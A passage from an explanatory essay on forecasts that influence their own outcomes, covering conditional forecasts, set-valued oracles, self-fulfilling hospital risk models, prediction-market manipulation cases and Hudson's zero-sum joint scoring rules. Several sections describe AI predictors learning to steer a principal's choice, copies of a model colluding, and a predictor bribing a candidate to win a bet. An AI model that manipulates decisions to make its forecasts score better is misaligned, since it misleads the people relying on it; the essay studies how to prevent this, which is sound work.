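The government that couldn't get a correct outbreak forecast could ask for two, one with social distancing and one without. Under that example's assumptions, the chance of an outbreak is 0 with distancing and 1 without it. Both forecasts stay correct after they are announced, and the government chooses distancing. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it predicts temperatures for several pollution scenarios.

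Boeken and colleagues call such a target "forecast-invariant", meaning that once the response is known, the forecast has no further effect on the outcome. This requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the response, and that no hidden factor influence both the response and the outcome. If people read the outbreak forecast and stay at home before the government acts, the forecast for "no distancing" can still change the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the principal knows only which variables can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is certain to exist only when the target is forecast-invariant.

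The bank run shows how demanding this is. A forecast conditional on whether the regulator guarantees deposits isn't enough, because depositors also read the forecast. The newspaper could make its forecast conditional on how many depositors withdraw their money, but that would assume most of the answer.

Even when a correct forecast exists, the advisor may not report it, because, as in the hiring example, it may prefer the response whose outcome is easiest to predict. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary score can prevent this for every way people might respond, even if every response always has some chance of occurring. For example, suppose drivers take a road with an even chance of a jam when the forecasts for all roads are correct, but take a different road, which is always clear, when the advisor gives that clear road a 0.1 chance of a jam. Under the quadratic score, the correct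 forecast earns 0.50 and the false one earns 0.98.

In theory, dividing the score by the probability of the response, as in a decision market with random choices, would correct this. A principal knows that probability when it runs its own lottery, but it rarely knows the probability of the public's response. Boeken and colleagues propose two other corrections.

The first applies when the principal chooses the response and knows that the expected utilities of any two actions differ by more than some amount Δ. It rewards the advisor with the utility obtained plus an accuracy bonus of at most Δ. If the best action is worth at least 0.1 more than any other, a bonus of at most 0.1 can't give the advisor a higher total reward for a worse one. The bonus can reward the whole forecast, including the risk of disaster, which Oesterheld and Conitzer showed is impossible when two actions may be equally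 good. But the principal has to know the gap in advance, and if the gap is close to zero, the accuracy bonus must be too.

The other repair removes the reward for predictability. With the Brier score, the expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where p is the forecast and q is the actual chance. The first part is the advisor's error and the second is the unpredictability of the event. The principal can estimate the second part from repeated outcomes and subtract it. Suppose ten similar banks each have a 0.9 chance of a run, and the advisor announced 0.9. The squared difference between the observed share of runs and 0.9 will average 0.009 because of luck. The correction also averages 0.009, so the advisor's expected penalty is zero.

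This method needs at least two independent outcomes for each response that occurs, and more to keep the payments from being very erratic, so it can't score a forecast about a single election. In the bank example, it would make it unprofitable to announce falsely that a run is certain, but forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all carry the same penalty of zero. The advisor would have no reason to lie but could still choose whether most of the banks fail.

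### Answering with an interval

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) proposes removing this choice by having the system report a range of probabilities that is determined by a rule fixed in advance. Unlike proposals that score only unread answers, this one concerns what will happen after someone reads the answer.

The rule starts from the chance of the event if the system declines to answer. Suppose that chance is 0.4 for a bank run. Announcing 0.4 would change it to 0.355, so the range must include 0.355. Announcing 0.355 would change it to 0.304, so the range must include that too. The system keeps extending the range until announcing any number in it would keep the chance within it, and then reports the result, which here is 0.1 to 0.4. If the chance without an answer were 0.7, the same procedure would give a range from 0.7 to 0.9.

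More generally, Heitzig requires the answer to be a set containing exactly the probabilities that could result if readers acted on the set or any part of it. If several sets qualify, the system must report the smallest. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest one exists, because enlarging a set can only add possible reactions. When the forecast has no influence, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

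The simple interval depends on two further assumptions. First, the actual chance must respond continuously to a single announced number and never fall when that number rises. Self-defeating forecasts, such as the one for congestion, break this condition. Second, readers' reactions to an interval must stay within the range of their reactions to the individual numbers in it. Heitzig's example of a startup whose founder is unsettled by an ambiguous forecast breaks this condition. In that example, if the answer doesn't have to be an interval, the smallest one is a range from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered points above it, which would be hard to explain.

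The smallest interval can also leave out important possibilities. A reader given the answer "0.1 to 0.4" wouldn't learn that the bank could also settle at a 0.9 chance of a run. Heitzig offers a wider version that includes every fixed point, here 0.1 to 0.9, and leaves open which version is better. When the chance of a run without an answer is near 0.6, a small error in estimating it can change whether the narrow interval extends down to 0.1 or up to 0.9.

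Heitzig aims to remove the system's discretion, but the answer can still cause harm. If the chance of a bank run is 0.7 without an answer, and depositors react to the midpoint of a published answer of "0.7 to 0.9", the chance rises to about 0.82. The system has not chosen this result, but the bank would have been safer if the newspaper had published nothing.

To implement the proposal, a developer would train one network to predict what would happen after each possible answer, and use a separate search to find the interval. The developer could reward the network with an ordinary accuracy score, provided that the network gets no training signal about which answer the search selected. The network must predict accurately what would follow many answers that have not been published, but Heitzig acknowledges that outcomes are available only for the answer the system gives.

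## Risk scores in hospitals and bets in prediction markets

Doctors who stop treating a patient because they expect no recovery never find out whether they were right. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, a paper on forecasting for coma patients, describes an imaginary 62-year-old called Hans whose brain goes without oxygen during a cardiac arrest. Doctors restart his heart, but he stays in a coma. After several days of tests they forecast severe and lasting damage, they and his family agree to withdraw life support, and he dies. The decision may well be reasonable, but Hans would have died even if the forecast had been wrong.

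According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, the most common cause of death among patients who reach post-resuscitation care is withdrawal of life support after a forecast of poor recovery. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* covers 2,391 people who were comatose after resuscitation, 1,431 of whom died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. Experts who reviewed those deaths believed 913 of the patients had some chance of recovery with continued treatment. The chance may have been small in many cases, so we can't infer from this figure how many would have recovered.

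Withdrawing treatment also hides errors in the test used to make the forecast. Suppose a test identifies 100 patients as beyond recovery, but ten of them would recover with continued treatment. If doctors withdraw treatment from 90 of the 100 at random, about nine of those ten die. Only about one patient recovers, so the test appears to be wrong 1% of the time when its real error rate is 10%.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. In the example, the hospital would look mainly at the ten patients it continued to treat, one of whom recovers. This gives the right error rate if those ten were chosen at random. But real doctors tend to continue treating the patients who look most promising, so those ten would make the test look worse than it is.

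### How a harmful model can look more accurate

A hospital's statistical model has no stake in whether a patient lives, and affects the patient only through doctors who act on its forecast. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows when such a model can harm patients and still look accurate afterwards.

In the main example, radiotherapy has side effects, so a medical centre wants to give it to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre builds a model that predicts who will survive six months and treats only patients with good forecasts. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse forecasts, but they are also the ones radiotherapy helps.

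The numbers in this example are invented. The centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours, of whom 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. It also has 100 with fast-growing tumours, of whom 40 survive with radiotherapy and 20 without it. The centre used to give every patient radiotherapy, so the model forecasts a 0.7 chance of survival for the first group and 0.4 for the second.

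Hospitals often judge a model by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor got a higher survival forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. If the model sorts patients into only two groups, one with a better forecast than the other, the AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the better forecast and the share of patients who died who had the worse one.

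| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated | All 200 | The 100 with slow-growing tumours |
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 | 20 |
| Share of survivors who had the better forecast | 70/110 = 0.64 | 70/90 = 0.78 |
| Share of deaths that had the worse forecast | 60/90 = 0.67 | 80/110 = 0.73 |
| AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |
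| Average quadratic score | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises because the patients who lose their treatment already had the worse forecast. The quadratic score rises too, even though the forecast of 0.4 for fast-growing tumours is now wrong. If the centre retrains the model on its new records, the forecast for that group falls to 0.2 and the average score rises again, to 0.63.

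The centre could have treated only the patients with fast-growing tumours. All 110 survivors would still have lived, and 100 people would have avoided the side effects, but the AUC would have stayed at 0.65. A centre that tried both rules and kept the one with the higher AUC would keep the rule that causes 20 extra deaths.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their general result for two groups of patients. They assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that the new rule treats only one group, that the mix of patients stays the same, and that no outcome is certain in either group. If the hospital treats the patients with the better survival forecasts, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chances, the AUC can't fall after deployment. Whether patients benefit depends on the earlier policy. If the hospital used to treat no one, a higher AUC means the treatment is helping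 the patients with good forecasts. If it used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means patients with poor forecasts are dying for lack of treatment.

A model can also score worse because it helps patients. Suppose that without a drug, 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and that the drug would cut the high-risk number to 20. If a hospital that treated no one starts giving the drug to the high-risk group, it prevents 20 heart attacks, but the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that took this drop as a sign of failure might withdraw a useful model.

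Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated a range of treatment effects and found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment, in some cases even when the treatment's effect didn't differ strongly between the groups. The problem therefore doesn't require extreme assumptions, but the simulations don't show how common it is in real hospitals.

Another common check, calibration, would flag the model in the radiotherapy example. A model is calibrated if its forecasts match the observed frequencies, so that 40 per cent of the patients with a forecast of 0.4 survive. After deployment, only 20 per cent of them do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after deployment has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. A loss of calibration can therefore show that a model has had an effect, but the heart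 drug would cause it too, so the hospital still has to find out whether the effect was good. Retraining restores calibration, so the check no longer flags the model.

### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Pneumonia patients with asthma once had a lower death rate than other pneumonia patients, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. Zezulka and Genin discuss this case, from a Pittsburgh study, in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*. A model trained on the hospital records predicts a low risk of death for asthma patients. If doctors used it to admit only high-risk patients, they would send asthma patients home, and more of them would die. Acting on the forecast would make it wrong, but the unexpected deaths would at least alert doctors to the mistake.

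In their other case, there is no such warning. Caseworkers at an employment service use forecasts of long-term unemployment to allocate a limited number of places on training programmes. Some policymakers want to keep the best places for people at moderate risk because they think people at high risk won't benefit. Under that policy, the high-risk group goes without training and stays unemployed, which looks like proof that the forecast was right and that nothing could have helped.

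Earlier work by Zezulka and Genin on Swiss administrative data suggests that this would be a mistake. High-risk workers were less likely to get into the most effective programmes, although they stood to gain the most from them. Giving them priority would narrow the gap between men's and women's chances of finding work without raising average long-term unemployment.

A self-defeating forecast can be what the principal wants. A forecast of high risk is useful if it leads doctors to give a treatment that saves the patient, even though the forecast then turns out wrong.

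### Testing against the treatment that doctors did not give

Zezulka and Genin recommend forecasting what would happen to each person under each option, as in the minister's conditional forecasts. A doctor would see a pneumonia patient's risk of death if sent home and if admitted to hospital. Asthma would raise the risk at home, so the doctor would know to admit a patient who has it.

These forecasts are harder to check than to make. If every asthma patient went to intensive care, the records contain no outcomes for asthma patients sent home. Even if a few did go home, doctors probably chose the healthiest. To test the forecasts, a hospital needs patients in each group who received each option for reasons unrelated to their chances of recovery, or records detailed enough to correct for how doctors chose between the options. Random assignment would provide such patients, but no hospital should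 randomly send home asthma patients who might die without intensive care.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial instead. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or clinics can see the model's forecasts, then compare outcomes for all patients in the two groups. In the radiotherapy example, 55 per cent of patients would survive in clinics without the model and 45 per cent in clinics with it. The trial shows whether the model leads to better decisions, even though nobody learns what would have happened to any one patient under the other treatment.

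Researchers can partly check forecasts for cardiac arrest patients in countries and communities that have legal, cultural or religious objections to withdrawing treatment. Doctors there can see whether patients with poor forecasts recover. *Combination strategy for prognostication* describes studying these patients as a way to limit the bias, although patients and hospitals in such places may differ from those elsewhere.

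The second check is to delay the decision. *Fever management with or without a temperature control device*, the protocol for a randomised trial in cardiac arrest patients, forbids doctors to withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome before a formal assessment has been made. A doctor who doesn't know which treatment the patient received makes this assessment 72 hours after the patient enters the trial. The protocol allows exceptions, such as irreversible failure of several organs. The delay prevents doctors' early pessimism from leading to deaths that seem to confirm it, but if treatment stops after the assessment, nobody learns whether the assessment was right.

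### Betting on something the bettor can decide

Unlike a hospital's model, a trader in a prediction market earns money by being right and may be able to make the event happen. On 30 October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended its quarterly earnings call with the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) reported that users of the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket had been betting on which words would be said on the call, in a market worth $84,000.

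The incident shows how easy it can be to cause the event people are betting on, though it doesn't show that Armstrong made any money. A speaker who bought contracts on "Web3" for 10 cents each, with a payout of $1, could earn 90 cents per contract by saying the word.

Kalshi's Rule 5.17(z) forbids anyone with influence over an event to trade on it, "no matter the scale and importance of the influence". Under this rule, Kalshi fined two political candidates $2,246 and $6,229 for trading on their own candidacies and suspended each for five years, according to Akin Gump's *CFTC Targets George Santos for Manipulative Trading in State of the Union* (2026). The rule covers trades, so it would stop an executive from betting on a call but not from saying words during the call that other people had bet on.

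The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets in the United States, settled its first case of prediction market manipulation on 31 July 2026. George Santos, a former congressman, had traded on whether he would attend the president's State of the Union address on 24 February. Akin Gump summarises the CFTC's account:

1. Santos bought "Yes" contracts from 12 February. On 22 February he asked on social media what suit he should wear to the address. The price of "Yes" rose sharply, and he sold all his contracts at a profit.
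2. On 23 February he posted that his trip had become "a nightmare", and the price fell. Hours later he posted a video insisting he would attend, and the price rose again. About 40 minutes after the video, he began buying "No".
3. On the day of the address he posted that he was watching from an airport. The price of "No" rose, and he sold at a profit.

Santos gave up profits of $17,569.98 and agreed to a $17,500 penalty and a three-year trading ban, Newsday reported. He neither admitted nor denied the findings, and his lawyer said he hadn't meant to deceive anyone. Kalshi banned him for life and fined him another $71,356, according to WNYC's *Kalshi bans former congressman George Santos for life*. If he pays all three sums, he will have paid about six times his profit. Leaving aside the bans, a penalty of that size deters traders only if they expect to be caught more than about one time in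 six.

The CFTC's case, as Akin Gump describes it, is based on misleading posts about an event that Santos could influence. It doesn't include a finding that he stayed away to win the bet, and he blamed his absence on a delayed flight. He sold both positions before the result, so his profit came from moving the price. An advisor can't profit this way from a single forecast that the principal scores against the final outcome.

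False prices can also last. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made trades that randomly shifted prices in 817 markets. The effects had partly faded after 60 days but were still visible. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. The trades changed only the prices, but anyone who relied on those prices for advice would have received a distorted forecast.

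Bettors can also try to tamper with the measurement that settles a bet. Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that in April 2026 French police were investigating possible tampering with a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris. According to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets*, an unknown user won about $34,000 on temperatures that the market had given less than a 1 per cent chance, and the French weather service filed a complaint. If someone did heat the sensor, the winning forecast matched the official record but not the actual temperature.

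### What traders did when they could change the result

In the autumn of 2010, researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute ran a market in which more than 200 students traded on the ratings that the instructors of ten classes would receive. The students in each class gave new ratings every two weeks, so a student could bet on a low rating for their own instructor and then give one.

In *Instructor Rating Markets*, Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2013) found little evidence that raters tried to do this. Prices predicted future ratings better than past ratings did, mostly because of trades by students in the class. In slides on the same study, Das (2016) reports that the ratings for seven computer science classes correlated at 0.86 with the institute's official ratings, so the betting doesn't seem to have distorted them much. But the students traded with play money for prizes, and each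 controlled only one rating among many. Das suggests they may have been too public-spirited to cheat or may have had too little to gain.

Much more money was at stake in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract, launched on 12 February 2026. It pays $1 if Bitcoin's price is higher at the end of a five-minute period than at the start. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied whether traders who held the contract pushed Bitcoin's price past its starting level just before the period ended.

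Suppose a trader holds 20,000 "up" contracts and the price is almost exactly where it started. If buying Bitcoin in the last few seconds raises the chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65, the contracts become worth $3,000 more on average. The trader gains if buying and reselling the Bitcoin costs less than that.

After the launch, net buying or selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each period. The increase was about 3.9 times as large in periods when the bet was close to even as in other periods. In those close periods, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a movement caused by real news would have lasted longer.

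Dai and colleagues then examined the tenth of periods with the largest final burst of trading relative to the period's usual level, about 1,600 periods. When a burst went against a side that the market had given a 90 to 100 per cent chance of winning, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal periods. A large burst of honest trading would also overturn some bets, so the reversals are better evidence than this comparison that the traders were pushing the price.

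Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, as likely manipulators. These accounts made $8.2 million in the suspect periods, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. Since the researchers chose the accounts by their profits in those periods, those profits alone are weak evidence of manipulation. But the same accounts only broke even the rest of the time, which is hard to explain if they were just better at forecasting. A principal who chose advisors by total winnings would have chosen these traders.

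A rule change in August 2026 provided a further test. Polymarket began to settle the contract on an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. Raising the price by $12 for ten seconds now raises that average by only $2. After the change, the unusual trading before the close largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that met the same criteria had made $7.4 million in the suspect periods during the 79 days before the change, and they made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall could be due to chance, since the researchers had selected past winners, but chance wouldn't explain why the bursts of trading largely stopped.

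A longer contract also helped. At the close of Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts, final trading rose by about 7 per cent, with no detectable effect on the price. Both remedies work because other people's trades also move the Bitcoin price, so one trader has to overcome more of them. Neither helps when one person decides the result by saying a word or staying at home. In those cases an exchange can ban that person from trading or refuse to list the contract.

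## Two predictors paid only for beating each other

Rewarding a predictor for accuracy gives it a reason to steer the event, because its reward rises when the event becomes easier to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) proposes to cancel that gain by using two or more predictors and rewarding each with its own accuracy score minus the average score of its rivals. If the event becomes easier to predict, all their scores rise by the same amount, so no predictor's reward changes.

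The published version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of an intensive care unit that provides extra care when a patient's forecast chance of dying exceeds 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the chance of dying is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A single predictor rewarded for accuracy does best by announcing exactly 70 per cent, which leaves these patients without the care. Asking for a separate forecast under each option doesn't help. The predictor can truthfully forecast a 90 per cent chance of death without extra care and falsely forecast an even higher chance with it. The unit then withholds the care, so the predictor is scored only on its true forecast.

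### How the competition works

Each predictor forecasts the result of every action. The principal judges each action by the most favourable forecast anyone gave for it, then takes the action that looks best. Only the forecasts for that action count towards the payments. With two predictors, each receives

its own score − its rival's score,

where the score can be any symmetric, strictly proper rule, such as the logarithmic or the quadratic one. The payments always add up to zero.

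In the earlier example, a company chooses between developer A, whose chance of finishing on time is 0.5, and developer B, whose chance is 0.25. A single predictor with a logarithmic score gained by understating A's chance as 0.2. The table shows the results for one of two predictors, assuming both know the true chances. Scores use natural logarithms.

| Its forecasts for A and B | Rival's forecasts for A and B | Company hires | Its expected payment |
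|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0.25 | A | −0.22 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.5 and 0.25 | B | −0.25 |
| 0.2 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.25 | B | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.25 | 0.2 and 0.25 | A | 0.22 |

If one predictor is honest, the other can no longer change the decision by understating A, because the company acts on the honest forecast of 0.5. The dishonest predictor loses about 0.22 for its worse forecast. It can still change the decision by exaggerating B, but the company then chooses B and tests the exaggerated forecast.

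### Why only the right decision is stable

A set of reports is an equilibrium if no predictor can gain by changing its own report while the others keep theirs. With two predictors, both must expect a reward of zero in any equilibrium, since either can guarantee itself zero by copying the other. So a pair of reports is not an equilibrium if either predictor could expect more than zero by changing its own report.

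Suppose both predictors exaggerate B's chance as 0.6, so the company hires B. If one corrects its forecast to 0.25, the rival's 0.6 still gets B hired, and the corrected forecast outscores the false one by about 0.25. If both instead understate A's chance as 0.2, either can report 0.5, which gets A hired and earns that predictor 0.22, as in the last row of the table. Hudson's proof extends both arguments to any number of predictors, actions and outcomes. In every equilibrium, the principal takes the action it would choose if it knew the truth, and all the forecasts for that action are correct.

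The predictors can still misreport B's chance, but only within limits. Under the logarithmic score, if both put it at 0.01, one of them could instead claim slightly more than 0.5. The company would then hire B, and the exaggerated forecast would score better than the rival's 0.01. The same is true of any shared forecast for B below about 0.08, so the predictors can't settle on one that low. Under the quadratic score, they can even settle on zero, because a rival would have to claim more than 0.5 to get B hired, and that is no closer to the truth.

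A principal may be reluctant to act on the most optimistic forecast alone. Hudson shows that it can average the forecasts instead if there are exactly two predictors and it judges risky prospects consistently, as an expected utility maximizer does. Averaging can fail with three predictors. Suppose the true chances are 0.95 for A and 0.9 for B, but all three predictors report 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. If one of them switches to 1 for A and 0 for B, the averages become 0.4 and 0.6, so the company still hires B and no predictor gains by exposing the error. With two predictors, the same switch would make the averages 0.55 and 0.45, and the company would hire A.

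Another decision rule gives the predictors a strict incentive to be honest about every action. The principal takes an action on which the predictors disagree, if there is one, and otherwise takes the best action. But predictors with even slightly noisy forecasts will always disagree about something, so the principal would in effect choose at random.

### No other symmetric payment works

Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result for symmetric scores concerned a single advisor. Hudson proves that, with several advisors, a symmetric payment can avoid this result only by being zero-sum in this way. The payment must equal the predictor's own proper score minus the average of the others', apart from an amount that the predictor's report can't affect. The theorem applies only to payments that make honesty about the chosen action strictly best whatever the others report. *Safe Predictive Agents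 with Joint Scoring Rules*, an informal account of the same project, explains that without this condition someone could alter the payments in situations that never arise in equilibrium. Hudson concludes that the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build it in.

The asymmetric score for hiring and the sale of shares in a project both treat good and bad outcomes differently, so they are not counterexamples. They require the principal to assign a number to the outcome, whereas a symmetric score requires only a record of which outcome occurred. But the principal still has to ask about the right outcomes. If managers tend to overrate projects like B and ask what rating they themselves will give, competition will produce an honest forecast of a misleading rating.

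### Choosing among many actions

Predictors can use conditional forecasts to steer the principal if the principal describes the actions too vaguely. Suppose a diner asks only which restaurant to choose, not which dish to order. A forecast that the meal will disappoint might lead the diner to order a cheap dish instead of an expensive one. More detailed descriptions remove this influence but multiply the number of actions.

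The principal can choose among 1,000 possible plans without getting a forecast for each one. It divides the plans into two halves, asks what would happen if it chose from each half, and then divides the better half again. After about ten rounds, one plan is left. In the last round, the principal compares two single plans and takes the better one. Predictors who foresee this will forecast the result of the better plan in each pair one round earlier, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round.

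As a shortcut, the principal can first ask one predictor, scored for ordinary accuracy, which plan the principal will choose. The competing predictors then forecast the result of that plan and the result of choosing from all the others, and in equilibrium this single comparison is enough.

### Random choices without the dangerous options

Under Chen and colleagues' weighted scores, the principal had to give every action some chance, even a ruinous one. With competing predictors, the principal can limit its randomizing to the actions it would be willing to take if it knew the truth. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the forecasts for all of those actions are then correct, and that the principal takes each action with the same probability as it would with that knowledge.

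For example, the company could hire the best developer 99 per cent of the time and the second best 1 per cent of the time, and never hire a dangerous third one. The decision rule has to meet some mild conditions, such as not dropping a developer because their forecast improved. The company doesn't divide the scores by the hiring probabilities, so rare choices don't produce enormous payments. This also makes the incentive weak, because a mistake about the second developer affects the payment only 1 per cent of the time.

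### What happened in training

Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the circumstances. A neural network with random settings determined the true chance of each outcome. The simulated principal had randomly generated preferences and chose among the actions at random, but was more likely to choose those with better forecasts.

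Another network learned to forecast the outcomes under a logarithmic score. Training adjusts a network in whatever direction improves its score, and Hudson's calculation of that direction included the forecasts' effect on the principal's choice. The network could therefore learn to raise its score by changing which action the principal took.

Without any intervention, the network became the most accurate of all at forecasting the chosen action. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, at which point the principal's utility stopped improving. The errors reinforced each other because, as the forecast for an action got worse, the network gained more by keeping the principal away from that action and less by correcting the forecast.

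Hudson tried two forms of zero-sum training. In one, the network competed against a fixed copy of itself that made identical forecasts. In the other, randomly switching off parts of the network produced two slightly different forecasts, which competed against each other. In both, accuracy improved for the chosen action and across all actions, and the principal's utility kept rising and reached a higher level.

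A second experiment started with a network that had already learned to steer. Both forms of zero-sum training reduced the steering, as did removing the principal's choice from the training calculation. The version with two different forecasts reduced steering faster than removing the choice did, and ended with better accuracy and higher utility. It also did better than training against an identical copy, but that difference was not statistically significant. Hudson writes in the abstract that the method "can eliminate previously learned manipulative behavior", but describes the measured results in the paper as decreases.

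Training against an identical copy had almost the same effect as removing the choice. When both forecasts are the same, the reward is zero whichever action the principal takes, so the network gains nothing by influencing the choice. A developer who knows where training creates the incentive to steer could remove it without competition. Competition would be more useful if steering arose in another way, for example because a model searched for the forecast with the best expected score, or because developers kept whichever model scored best after deployment. Hudson lists both possibilities, but the simulation didn't test them.

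### When one predictor knows more

The proofs assume that all predictors know the true chances. Suppose instead that one of them knows nothing and reports 0.5 for both developers, and that the company averages the two forecasts. If the informed predictor is honest, the company hires A, and both predictors score the same. If it understates A as 0.2, the averages are 0.35 for A and 0.375 for B. The company then hires B, and the informed predictor expects a reward of 0.13 because it can forecast B better than its rival can. It therefore gains by lying, which competition was meant to prevent. Acting on the most favourable forecast instead of the average wouldn't reliably fix this, because the ignorant predictor rates B as highly as A.

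Private information also makes it hard to say what an honest forecast is. If a predictor rates A poorly and the company hires A anyway, the rival must have rated A highly, perhaps with good reason. The forecast for A counts only if A is hired, so the predictor does best by allowing in advance for what the rival may know, rather than reporting its present belief. *Safe Predictive Agents* reports that much of the project was spent looking for a payment that would work with private information, and that the search led to scepticism that one exists.

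Two copies of the same AI model would have the same information, but to have a reason to be honest, each copy must treat the other's report as fixed. A copy that reasons "whatever I report, my twin will report too" expects a reward of zero for any forecast, true or false, and so has no reason to be honest. *Safe Predictive Agents* describes preventing this reasoning as an open problem. It also suggests that similarly capable models might find it too hard to guess where they have an advantage, but treats this as a stopgap that may not hold for very powerful systems.

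### Collusion and outside interests

Two predictors can't both profit at the principal's expense, because their payments add up to zero. But they can lie together without reducing their payments. If both report 0.2 for A, which is too low, the company hires B and each predictor still receives zero. Either could earn 0.22 by breaking the agreement, so the agreement is unstable as long as the predictors care only about their payments.

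A predictor with its own interest in the decision can get B hired without an accomplice. Against an honest rival, it only has to claim that B's chance is just above 0.5. Under the quadratic score, this lowers its expected payment by twice the square of the gap between the two developers' chances, so an outside interest worth 0.02 is enough to promote a developer whose chance is 0.1 lower than the best one's. Competition removes the bias that an accuracy score creates, but a bias that the advisor already has can only be outweighed, by making the payments larger so that the same interest can overcome only a smaller gap.

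The scheme also fails to stop a predictor that can act on the world directly. A commenter on *Safe Predictive Agents* imagines an election that everyone expects Bob to win. One predictor bribes Bob to withdraw, then bets on Alice. It gets a large reward because its rival is wrong, though it would get none for making the election more predictable for everyone. The reply is that a predictive model can by default only make predictions, but this doesn't cover an AI system that can also send messages or use other tools.

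### A simpler pair of advisors

A principal can get much of the same benefit by using two experts. The first recommends an action and receives a share of the result. The second forecasts the outcome of that action and is scored on accuracy. The principal gets the best action the first expert knows of and an honest forecast of that action's full range of outcomes. The two experts don't need the same information, which is a considerable advantage over Hudson's method.

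Hudson's method has the advantage that the principal never has to convert the result into a payment. It also works for principals who don't maximize expected utility, such as a company that rejects any plan with more than a 5 per cent chance of bankruptcy and ranks the rest by profit. But the principal must compare forecasts covering every possible outcome of every action it considers, which may be harder than judging the one outcome that occurs. Which method is better depends largely on whether the principal is more easily misled by a forecast or by a result.

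### Competing to look better informed

People can see the results of a government's decisions, but not what the opposition's proposals would have achieved. In *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*, Babichenko (2026) asks whether an outside observer can work out which side is better informed, meaning which side knows everything the other knows and more. Over many rounds, the observer sees what the decision-maker chose, what the adviser recommended and how the chosen option turned out. Both sides care only about being judged the better informed.

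Babichenko mainly studies "scoring tests", in which each round gets a score and the average score decides the winner. When both sides choose at the same time, one such test always identifies the better informed side in the long run. With two options, its score for a round is the value of the result if the sides chose the same option, and minus that value if they chose differently. The decision-maker wins if the average is zero or more.

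Suppose one option is worth 9 and the other 1. If only the adviser knows which is which, the decision-maker can do no better than toss a coin. The adviser names the worse option every time, so the score is −9 when the coin picks the better option and 1 when it picks the worse, an average of −4. A decision-maker who also knows the values can guarantee an average of zero by choosing the better option one time in ten. This strategy wins the test but gives the public an average of 1.8 instead of 9.

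Babichenko proves that with two options, no scoring test can both identify the better informed side and guarantee more than half of the attainable welfare, and a coin toss already achieves half. This is because the decision-maker's knowledge has to affect how often it picks each option. If one option always scored higher on the test, the decision-maker would pick it even after learning that the other was slightly better, and the test couldn't measure what the decision-maker had learned. The decision-maker therefore has to keep choosing the worse option some of the time.

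If one side sees the other's choice first, no scoring test works in general. There is an exception when the adviser speaks first and the decision-maker only accepts or rejects a risky project. When the decision-maker goes first, an adviser may know that rejecting a project was wrong but cannot prove it.

These limits are weaker for other kinds of test. The observer could apply the scoring test only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and reward good results in the rest. Only 100 of the first 10,000 rounds would then be test rounds, so the welfare loss would become negligible over time. The observer would still identify the better informed side with a probability as close to 1 as it liked.

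The observer could also ask both sides to forecast the result of the option taken, and select the side with the smaller average squared error. An adviser who doesn't know which option will be taken would submit a forecast for each. The better informed side wins, but the decision-maker might still pick options because they give it a lead over the adviser, as the informed predictor did when it got B hired. To prevent this, Babichenko gives the decision-maker a small additional chance of being selected, which rises with the results it achieves.

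## Scoring only the answers nobody reads

A forecast can't cause a bank run or help anyone if nobody reads it. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed hiding a few of a system's answers at random, letting people read the rest, and rewarding the system only for the hidden ones. They call this system a counterfactual oracle because each answer describes what would happen if nobody read it. The event that hides an answer is called an erasure.

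### How the reward works

A question to a counterfactual oracle goes through four steps.

1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can check later, such as a company's share price in three months. The oracle writes an answer, o.
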